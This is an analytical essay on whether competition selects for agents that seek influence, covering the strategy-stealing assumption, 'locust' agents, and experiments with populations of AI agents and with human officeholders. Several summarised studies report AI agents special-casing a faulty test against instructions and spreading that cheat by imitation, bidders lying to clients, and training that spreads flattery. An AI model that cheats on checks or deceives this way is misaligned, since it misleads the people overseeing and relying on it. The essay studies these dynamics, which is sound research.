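In some board games, the player who moves second can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument. Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) applied the idea to competition for the future in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one with goals that people don't share) could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use.

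Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Suppose also, following an argument by Jessica Taylor, that the people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI does, so people as a whole should expect to keep 99%.

The easiest strategy to copy is gathering money. An AI working for people can make the same investments as its rival and direct the profits to those people. Other strategies rely on cooperation with agents that share the same values. Another agent can copy such a strategy if its own values are at least as common, but not if they are rarer.

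Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, some of which concern changes within agents. For example, human values shift between generations, and people may be easier to persuade of a simple ideology than of subtle values. Such conversions belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

Other failures let agents with certain values grow faster, and so affect the selection term. AI systems or institutions may be easier to build if their goal is easy to measure. Agents with simple, explicit goals may form a coalition more easily than people who are still working out what they want. People also depend on food, ecosystems and one another's company, so a rival that needs none of these can make threats that people can't make in return. Christiano considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important failure, because building a very capable AI doesn't help people who can't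 make it serve their goals.

People also want things other than long-run influence. If the AI devotes its whole 1% to the future and people devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI has 1 of the 10.9 units competing for long-run influence, or about 9%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. In effect, he divides each person into a part that cares about the present and a part that cares about the future. The first part spends its budget and stops competing, while the second invests like the AI and loses no more ground. This fits someone who sets aside a fund and never touches it, but someone who draws on the fund every year keeps falling behind, like the art-lover who spends as it goes.

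Wei Dai called this treatment "too glib", arguing that if people would on reflection give the future much more weight than they do now, even a one-time loss could take away much of what they care about. Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand, especially if their own AI systems deferred to their mistakes. Christiano shared some of this worry and added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

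Christiano says the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on while looking for exceptions. Twenty-three readers of the essay estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. They were volunteers, but the spread suggests that people who know the argument well don't regard it as settled.

### Agents that want only growth

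In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for values that would win even if people could align AI with any goal they chose. He set aside arms races and similar waste, which everyone involved would prefer to avoid and might end by agreement. The harder case for him was a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted paperclips would refuse, because it could have turned the galaxy into paperclips. The locust would accept. Other agents can't bargain with it to slow down, because it wants speed and consumption. They can copy its strategy, but only by destroying the resources they were competing for.

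How much the extra speed helps depends on where the agents start. If civilisations expand from distant places, the faster one gains only about 3% more territory. But if two agents set out from the same place in the same direction, the faster one reaches every galaxy first and may leave nothing for the other.

Agents might also use up resources to send more ships. Suppose two agents each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each uses up part of its half, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they used. If each wants to end up with as much as possible, it uses up 0.25 of a galaxy, keeps 0.25 and wins half of the new one, ending with 0.75.

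If one of them is replaced with a locust that cares only about new territory and uses up its entire 0.5, the other agent does best by using up about 0.21. The locust then ends with 0.71 and the other agent with 0.59. If the other agent copied the locust, it would end with only 0.5.

| Agent's approach | Total when its rival holds back | Total when its rival is a locust |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back to keep resources | 0.75 | 0.59 |
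| Uses up everything, like a locust | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Burning everything leaves the locust with less than it could have had, but with 55% of what remains. If these two agents are the only ones, selection has favoured the locust. But in a large population that competes in many separate pairs, an agent that holds back ends up with more than a locust would against the same kind of rival, so the locusts' share of the total falls on average. Locusts have an advantage only if there are few competitors or if the whole prize goes to whoever arrives first.

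A locust is also a special case among influence-seekers. An agent that wanted as much influence as possible would count the resources it kept as influence, so it would use up only 0.25. In this contest it would behave exactly like a patient art lover, as Christiano's argument predicts.

Carlsmith acknowledges that he chose the locust to make the assumption fail, and that it would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over one's own. He also doubts that agents form a single ranking from weak to strong, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The practical question is whether values with a large enough advantage will arise and become established.

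### Scruples, threats and time to reflect

Like Hendrycks, Carlsmith thinks that agents that refuse to lie, cheat or steal may be at a disadvantage. He also worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent could copy only by doing what it wants to prevent. He points out that the record of successful liberal societies, which some people find reassuring, covers only about a century and a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

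Christiano accepts that strong scruples about how to gain resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. A majority doesn't have to match a minority's methods if it can stop the minority from using them. The outcome therefore depends on who is in the majority when the unscrupulous agents appear, and on whether anyone can recognise them.

Threats can give a small group an advantage that a large group can't copy. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of the influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents with the other 99% would gain nothing by making the same threat.

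A cautious agent can lose even when both sides have the same moves. Suppose firms A and B are racing to develop a technology that could destroy everyone. Winning is worth 3 to either firm, and destruction is worth 0. A values a win by its rival at 2, since everyone survives, but B values a win by its rival at 0. A moves first, then B, and each may gamble, pass or give up. A gamble ends the race, with a 60% chance that the gambler wins and a 40% chance of destruction. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

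If A passes, B will gamble, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A would then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A could gamble first and expect 1.8, but giving up is worth 2. So A gives up, and B wins without taking any risk. An agent that valued only its own influence would be in B's position, because losing would leave it with no influence whether or not anyone else survived.

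Reflection takes time, and Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents might get ahead even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Christiano's emphasis on flexible influence partly answers this, because an agent can gather resources first and decide later how to use them. This works for money in a bank, but less well for irreversible choices, such as whether to use a method that would cause suffering or what to build into probes that no one can call back.

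### Whether defence is easier than attack

If whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, locusts can't take what others already hold. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have this advantage in space. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation.

The argument depends on the distance between galaxies. An attacker in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but not a settlement that kept moving at random. Projectiles could steer as they approached, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and a small push would make them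 miss. An invading fleet would have to slow down in full view of the defenders.

This argument assumes known physics and a civilisation that has already spread out and prepared. Earth, by contrast, is a single target on a predictable orbit. The essay *Colder Wars* argues instead that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. A physical disaster that spreads through empty space could also overwhelm any defence, if anyone were able and willing to start it.

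Even if defenders had a strong advantage, the selection term wouldn't be zero from the start. If the first to arrive keeps a galaxy for good, arriving early matters more, and agents that skip reflection or use up resources for speed gain most during the settlement. After the settlement ends, each holder's share stays fixed whatever it values. Secure possession would also give the patient agent the time it needs to spend its resources without losing its place.

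### Far-sighted agents with bad values

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) splits Christiano's 2013 argument into three premises and doubts all of them: that people who care most about the future will influence it most; that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own by his standard; and that the future will be good if people with such values have most of the influence. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering.

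To examine the second premise, Crawford uses the replicator equation, which describes how a group's share *x* changes when its members spread at rate *f* and the population average is *f̄*:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

A group's share of the population grows whenever the group spreads faster than average. In one example, people who care about the future and roughly share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics who also care about the future start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group's share rises to just over 20% and then falls, because the growing share of fanatics eventually pushes the average rate above 1.5.

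Crawford thinks it implausible that fanatics would always spread faster, or that they never would. Careful altruism may appeal to more people in peaceful times, and its supporters may currently be closer to new technology. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly in times of fear, when people wanted simple answers and a strong group to belong to. They may also be more willing to use violence. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to how fast each would spread.

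A group's growth rate in this model can include converts as well as growth in existing members' resources. A fanatical movement that wins through conversion therefore doesn't contradict Christiano's claim that patient agents compete equally well. Its success does show that patient agents may fail to keep their values, or may lose potential allies to someone else's persuasion. Fanatics who win by seizing power directly challenge the claim, because their values let them use methods that others reject.

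Crawford's objection to the first premise goes further. People who care about the distant future have reason to hesitate before any drastic step, because they know how uncertain their plans are and how much is at stake, and they may doubt that they would still endorse their present values after more thought. Someone with short-term aims, by contrast, may reshape an institution for personal advantage and affect the next century by accident. Such accidents can affect how good the future is, but they don't show that short-sighted agents keep their influence. The hesitation matters more here, because an agent that waits for certainty may save its resources for too long, while others settle the questions it was thinking about.

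On the third premise, Crawford points out that altruists could control the development of advanced AI and still fail to give it the values they intended, or succeed and later regret their choice. The point concerns whether influence produces good results, not who ends up with it.

### Strategic skill as a substitute for adaptive values

An agent can do well in competition because it directly wants things that help it grow, or because it is good at working out what will help it grow and pursues that as a means to some other goal. In an online discussion about whether AI systems might retain a slight concern for humans, one commenter suggested that these two traits can substitute for each other under selection. An agent may have adaptive values, long-term strategic skill or some of each, and agents with too little of both lose out.

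The commenter expected the first advanced AI systems to be somewhat short-sighted and inconsistent, much as humans are. Selection would at first act mainly on their values, and later, as more agents became able to plan over very long periods, mainly on skill. The fewer generations pass before that point, the more likely a small concern for humans, or for art, is to survive.

The earlier example shows how partial skill could slow selection without ending it. Suppose the agent that values art postpones nine-tenths of its spending. It then grows by 4.9% a period instead of 4%, and the influence-valuing agent takes about 2,400 periods to become ten times as large instead of 240. If a generation of agents lasts a few minutes, even 2,400 periods may not be long. But an agent that spends a millionth of its holdings each period would take about 2.4 million periods to fall that far behind, and other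 events might decide the outcome first.

However, acting on a small concern can sometimes take a lot of resources. Another participant in the discussion observed that an all-out race could heat the Earth until keeping humans alive required enormous shelters. An AI system that cared about humans only a little might be unwilling to build them, even if its concern had survived the whole competition.

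### When the selection term would vanish

Far-sightedness alone doesn't ensure that other agents grow as fast as influence-valuers. The other agents must also have the skill to act on their far-sightedness, and be able to put off what they want to do with their influence until the competition ends. For every strategy that helps influence-valuers grow, they must either have an equally effective one that they are willing to use or be able to stop influence-valuers from using theirs. They must also be no easier to threaten than influence-valuers, and have time to decide what they want before others decide for them.

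A departure from these conditions matters less if it causes a single loss at the start than if it creates a recurring disadvantage. When present-minded people spend their share, the mix of values changes once, but a scruple that lowers growth in every period keeps changing the mix until the disadvantage or the competition ends. Anyone who uses Christiano's argument to dismiss selection therefore has to show that the disadvantages of far-sighted agents with other aims are temporary, and that enough of these agents will still have influence when the disadvantages end.

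## What experiments with populations of AI agents show

Much of the disagreement so far is about how fast groups of agents with different values grow and how often agents change their values. Researchers can measure both in populations of AI agents, because they can copy or delete an agent, read its instructions and record which agent came from which.

### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which 20 agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent pays one unit for each token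 (a word or part of a word) it writes.

An agent goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero, and a new agent replaces it. The experimenters choose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and have the model rewrite that survivor's prompt for the new agent. Prompts therefore vary and are inherited, and profit determines which ones survive and are passed on. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them the payment rule or how well they did, so no agent can learn a better strategy during its life.

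Rewriting could still change the population without selection. If the model tends to make prompts more careful, for example, accuracy will rise even where it brings no payment. A neutral condition tests for this by removing payments and bankruptcies. In each round, the experimenters remove two agents at random and replace them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Variation and heredity remain, but the prompt no longer affects which agents survive. The selection term then differs from zero only by chance, so any steady trend comes from the transmission term.

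Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The averages were:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

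The payment rules explain why selection acted so quickly. To break even, an agent must get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market or write no more than 100 tokens in the token market. The average starting agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market and at that rate would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, which suggests that rewriting favours accuracy, though with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. To separate selection from this possible bias, Pilgrim and colleagues compared each market's last round with the neutral condition's. They attribute the accuracy market's higher accuracy to selection, along with the token market's lower accuracy and token use. The accuracy market's higher token use might have come from rewriting alone.

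Accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market and 29 in the neutral condition, but the difference probably understates the effect of selection. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy. In the token market, which replaced 1.99 agents a round, selection seems to have outweighed the opposing effect of rewriting. Separating the two effects exactly would require applying the Price equation to each round, using the record of each new agent's parent.

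Without a neutral condition, biased copying is easily mistaken for selection. Pilgrim and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the more successful half of a population advised the next generation, could not rule out this mistake. Cooperation rose among agents built on one model and fell among agents built on another, but these changes might have come from how each model writes new strategies rather than from selection.

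The token market also shows that selection can spread a trait that nobody pays for. Wrong answers earned no more than right ones, but selection favored prompts that told agents to keep silent, because these saved money. Accuracy collapsed as a side effect, since the model is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. A desire for influence could likewise spread without giving its holders any advantage if it tended to accompany something that customers pay for.

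### Traits that hitchhike in training

Something similar can happen when developers train a single model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the term "hitchhiking" for cases where training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it, and measures this with the Price equation.

The population consists of prompts paired with the responses a model might give, with each pair weighted by its probability. Each pair has a score for how strongly it shows some trait, such as flattery. A pair's growth factor is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average growth factor is always 1 because probabilities add up to 1.

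Suppose 20% of a model's responses flatter the user. A training step makes each of these responses 1.2 times as likely and every other response 0.95 times as likely. The flattering share rises to 24%, so the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The transmission term is zero because a flattering response is still flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Questions came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When only 10% or 25% were right, or when training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess among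 four options, so following it brought no extra reward.

The covariance matched the change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint. Since the equation is an identity, the close match mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough responses to estimate the covariance well.

They also tracked 15 features of another model's internal activity while it learned to solve word problems. Training can change how a model represents the same response internally, so the transmission term needn't be zero here. The researchers made it zero by freezing the part of the model in which they measured the features. The covariance then predicted the step-to-step changes with a correlation of 0.98.

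In a simulation with a fixed list of 8,192 prompt-response pairs, a trait became more common if it was correlated with the quality that earned reward. If no pair had the trait, it could not increase. A real language model gives a tiny probability to almost any response, but a very rare trait has almost no variance, so its covariance with reward is very small. This fits the earlier point that selection can spread a desire for influence only after something else has produced it.

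### One model that changes, or many variants that compete

Whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends on what we treat as one agent, as it did with the firms and their divisions. The four percentage points in the flattery example are selection if each response is a unit, but transmission if the whole model is.

The two descriptions fit together because many learning systems choose actions by using scores to set weights. An action's weight is the number *e* raised to the power of its score, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all actions. Adding a number to a score therefore multiplies that action's weight, just as growth multiplies an agent's holdings. Suppose a system chooses one action 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. If training adds 0.0953 to the first score and 0.0488 to the second, the weights grow by 10% and 5%. The first action's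 probability rises to 10.43%, as the influence-valuers' share did in the first worked example.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a learning rule of this kind and shows that it matches the replicator equation for a population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the general correspondence the "population-policy equivalence". Frank explains this correspondence starting with the population. As the variants cluster more tightly around their average, the covariance in the Price equation is replaced by the slope that a single learner follows when adjusting itself.

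The match is not always exact. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the change in an action's score is also proportional to how often the system already chooses that action. A rare behaviour therefore gains more slowly than it would in a population of separate agents growing at fixed rates.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, made the competing variants visible by training a model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

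Nobody had trained the model to refuse B questions at this stage, but refusal spread because it belonged to the same character as the rewarded behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove, for an idealised mixture of fixed policies, that training eventually eliminates every policy that earns less than the best. If several policies are equally good, the one that starts out most common gains on the others. A motive that was common before training might therefore beat a rarer one that earned just as much reward.

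The whole model is still the natural unit for questions about who ends up with influence. But describing training as selection helps predict the direction in which a model will change, because the outcome depends on which behaviours the model already shows and which of them earn reward. This description works less well when a model forms new motives by thinking about its old ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioural selection, names reflection and deliberation as the most important things missing from the essay's theoretical model.

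### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with no selection among agents, although it describes deception as the outcome of evolution. Two AI agents bid for a contract, and a third, playing the client, chooses between them. In one scenario, the client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, while the other can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say about themselves, so each can gain by lying.

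After a session, the bidder under study learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its own instructions. It does this once. The instructions vary, each agent inherits them from its earlier self, and the client's choice determines success. But nobody removes the losers or copies the winners, so the selection term is zero and any change belongs to the transmission term. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe this as an individual process rather than selection in a population.

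Ying and colleagues tested six models on 50 scenarios. The figures below are for bidders whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, and each range gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one lie | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns with a lie | 36–64% | 48–78% |

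Most of the deception was therefore present before the agents rewrote their instructions, and rewriting made it somewhat more frequent. The experiment also lacks a control like the neutral condition in the arithmetic market. Its "neutral" agents receive no advice about honesty, but they learn whether they won. Researchers would need another group that rewrote its instructions without learning the result to tell how much of the change came from competition and how much from rewriting itself.

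The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread once nearly everyone uses it. Testing whether deception is stable in this sense would require a population in which honest and deceptive bidders compete and the winners leave more copies of themselves.

It isn't clear that deceptive bidders would take over such a population. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, agents advised to win honestly also won often, and one model won every time. However, the advice did not always make them honest. Two of the three models lied in a smaller share of their turns than agents without advice, but made more false claims per session.

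*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) supports the earlier suggestion that unscrupulous agents have less of an advantage when others can recognise them. In the study, AI agents wrote programs that played games for them, and each program could read its opponent's code before acting. In these games, each side can gain by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Agents told to deceive where it helped did not do substantially better than their opponents.

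### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents can also change because of what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that treated that test as a special case, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

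Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. The share rose to 94% when they could see a record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, and fell to 4% when the record contained only honest work. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models compare may depend on the setting.

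The experiment varied which work agents could see. An agent could adopt a teammate's method, and an automatic check determined which submissions counted as successful. But successful agents got no extra copies or resources, and nobody removed the agents that failed. The selection term among agents is therefore zero, and the spread of cheating counts toward the transmission term.

The transmission term covers any difference between an agent and what it becomes, whatever the cause, so it applies here even though the agents had no parents and the population around them caused the change. Suppose 100 agents have equal influence and 10 of them cheat. Of the 90 honest agents, 30 can see a cheater. Vaid found in a network experiment that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If those rates apply here and the original cheaters carry on, about 14 honest agents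 start to cheat, and the cheaters' share rises from 10% to about 24%. The agents still have equal influence, so the whole rise is transmission. If only 10 honest agents could see a cheater, the rise would be about 6 points, so the conversion rate depends on the rest of the population even though the change takes place inside each agent.

A researcher studying ideas could instead trace each new cheat to the cheat it came from. A cheat that six agents copied would then have six descendants, and its spread would count as selection among ideas. This account and the one that traces agents are both correct, but only the latter shows which agents hold influence.

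Agents also cheated when they had no teammate's work to copy. In one test, Vaid told agents working alone that submissions passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated themselves.

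In the network experiment, each of 256 agents could see the work of six neighbours, but the work wasn't labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

Much of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. As in the experiments on drift in single agents, the model's weights never changed. A value that spread this way would have to enter training data or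 a lasting memory before successors could inherit it reliably.

### Whether any of the agents wanted influence

None of these four studies measured a desire for influence. The agents in the arithmetic market didn't know that money existed. Soubki and colleagues measured a tendency to follow hints, along with internal features they did not try to interpret. Ying and colleagues told their bidders to win, so lying served a goal they already had. Vaid's agents wrote code to pass a test, which does not show that they wanted anything beyond passing it.

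Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, came closer by telling agents to value power. They simulated communities of 25 residents, run on GPT-4o, who worked in shared factories and had to consume resources every day to survive. Residents could also give gifts to each other, attack each other and raise new members. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one value at a time, from a list of ten that psychologists use to compare people.

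When all residents valued power, the population stayed low. Stronger prompts to value power were associated with more betrayal and deception, and to some extent with more cooperation. Weakening this value also made communities more likely to collapse, so valuing power was not entirely harmful. In communities where only some residents valued power, the outcome changed abruptly when their share reached about 75%.

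These results concern how well whole communities survive, which can differ from how well power-valuers do within them. Suppose a community shrinks from 25 residents, 10 of whom value power, to 10 residents, 8 of whom value power. The power-valuers' share has doubled from 40% to 80% even though the community has lost most of its residents. To find the selection term, researchers would have to compare the survival and growth of power-valuers with those of other residents in the same community. They would also have to check whether new residents kept their parents' values.

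*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) compares agents with different dispositions in a simulated society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Selfish agents did badly across 20 runs, while agents that helped everyone, or helped those who helped them, had the most stable results. This counts against the assumption that competition always favours selfish agents, although the setting favoured helpful ones because survival depended on mutual help.

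Researchers could adapt the arithmetic market for a more direct test. Some agents would have the final aim of holding as much currency as possible, and others would want something that currency can buy. Both groups would know the rules and be able to plan. If Christiano's argument is right, the second group will keep up as long as it can postpone its spending until competition ends. Researchers could test this by varying the chance to postpone, and could use a neutral condition to check whether rewriting the prompts tends to turn one aim into the other.

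## What studies of people and organisations with power show

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is a claim about change within the people who hold it. Officials may also be corrupt because corrupt people are more likely to seek office. Suppose that 20% of the public would cheat for money but 40% of officials would. If researchers had tested the future officials before they took office and found that 32% would cheat, then 12 points of the 20-point gap would come from who became an official and 8 from how they changed afterwards. If everyone started with equal influence and officials ended up with all of it, the 12 and 8 points would be the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation.

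The main studies each measure either change within agents or selection among them, but not both. They took place in different countries and looked at different traits, so their results for change and selection can't be added together.

### What power does to the people who get it

Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won a local election with others who had narrowly lost. Luck matters much more in close races, so the two groups should have been nearly alike before one of them took office. Comparing all winners with all losers would have mixed the effect of office with whatever made the winners win. In behavioural games, the politicians in office showed more reciprocity, meaning they were more inclined to repay what others did for them.

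Politicians rely on reciprocity when they trade votes and help constituents, but also when they return a favour for a bribe. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues found that leaders in northern Mozambique who had taken community money were likely to reciprocate bribes in a game. The extra reciprocity in Zambia could therefore have made politicians easier to work with or to bribe.

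It also needn't reflect a change in their ultimate goals. A politician who learns that favours bring support has reason to return more of them as a means to other goals. Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay (2020), in *Reciprocity versus Reelection*, add that wanting re-election can limit an elected leader's reciprocity, so the reciprocity a researcher observes depends partly on the leader's incentives.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) assigned power at random, so any link between values and power was due to chance and the selection term is zero on average. In the first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school became leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers received. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead take 50 more points, which left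 the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders also had an option that gave them 150 more points and left their followers with 180 fewer in total.

Leaders had more power if they had more followers or more options. Bendahan and colleagues estimated the probability that a leader would choose an option that enriched the leader and reduced the group's total:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
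| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anyone became a leader, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% chose the option that reduced the group's total, and everyone saw this result. Each leader began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds the same 72 leaders also received the fourth option.

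Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the extra money, 47% of those with low power and 19% of those with high power never took it in the last ten rounds. At first, a high-power leader had an estimated 20% chance of taking extra money in all five rounds of a stage. This rose to 25% with more followers and 39% with the fourth option, while for low-power leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty behaved better at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Leaders with high testosterone changed more than others.

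Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power makes people feel less bad about breaking a norm. But the experiment also changed what leaders could gain and whom they would hurt. A leader who would break a norm for 100 points but not for 50 would behave well until the fourth option appeared, then take 150 points without their values having changed. Consistent with this, the larger of the two increases came when that option appeared.

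The added followers create a similar difficulty. The researchers kept the total loss at 60 points, so three followers lost 20 each, whereas a single follower lost all 60. Someone who mainly wants to avoid hurting any one person badly would find it easier to take the money from three people. Returning the leaders to one follower and three options would help to show whether their values had changed. If they went back to their earlier behaviour, the temptation had changed but probably not their values.

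Mead and colleagues (2018) tried to measure a change in the person more directly. As the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes, they recruited 206 people and told each that they had the best score on a leadership test. They then told half that they would be the boss in a group task and control their subordinates' rewards, and half that they would share control equally. Among people with high testosterone, the promise of power raised scores on the part of a narcissism questionnaire that covers entitlement and exploiting others. A stronger sense of entitlement is closer to a change in motives than a choice about money is, but it isn't the same as wanting power for its own sake, and the questionnaire can't show whether it would last.

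Outside the laboratory, the same person can behave differently in different jobs. *Who will attack the competitors?* examines which politicians attack their rivals in press releases. One comparison covers 41 people who changed roles over four election campaigns. For the same person, the odds of an attack were about 80% lower as head of government than in the study's baseline role. Perhaps voters expect dignity from a head of government, or others in the party can attack instead. Either way, the behaviour changed with the office, and the change can be explained without supposing that these politicians became kinder when they gained power.

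### Who wants power, and who gets it

To study selection into office, researchers need to measure people before they enter it. Hanna and Wang (2017) did this in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*. According to a 2014 draft of the paper, 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, and higher numbers paid more. Nobody could prove that a particular student lied, but an honest player's rolls should add up to about 147, and only about one honest player in a hundred would exceed 173. About 34% of the students reported totals above 173.

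Hanna and Wang then tested whether cheating with dice was associated with corruption at work. They gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had recorded through random visits over two years. Nurses who reported above-median scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Both differences are modest, and the students' answers don't show whether they would get such a job.

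India selects many civil servants by examination, so Hanna and Wang also asked whether screening for ability would make matters worse. It could do so if bribes especially attracted high-ability students, who give up better pay elsewhere to work in government. Cheating predicted the wish for a government job about equally well among students of high and low ability, which suggests that the examinations neither strengthen nor weaken the selection of dishonest people into government.

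Smaller studies had given mixed results. Hanna and Wang report that Banerjee, Baul and Rosenblat found a similar link between cheating and a preference for public work among 74 students in India, while Alatas and colleagues found no link among 60 students in Indonesia. The Indonesian study used a game that was openly about corruption, which may have made participants more guarded. Hanna and Wang likewise found that an explicit corruption game and direct questions about bribery did not reliably predict which jobs students wanted.

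The pattern is reversed in Denmark, which usually ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) invited 3,000 people who had enrolled in law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen to take part in an online experiment. Participants won money by guessing dice rolls, but saw each roll before they reported their guess. Barfort and colleagues estimated how often each person cheated by comparing their reported wins with the number expected from luck.

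Between 14% and 17% of the students hardly cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices had a cheating rate 10 percentage points lower than the others. This gap is about a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how much cheating rates varied between students, so many of the students who wanted public jobs still cheated, and many of the others were honest.

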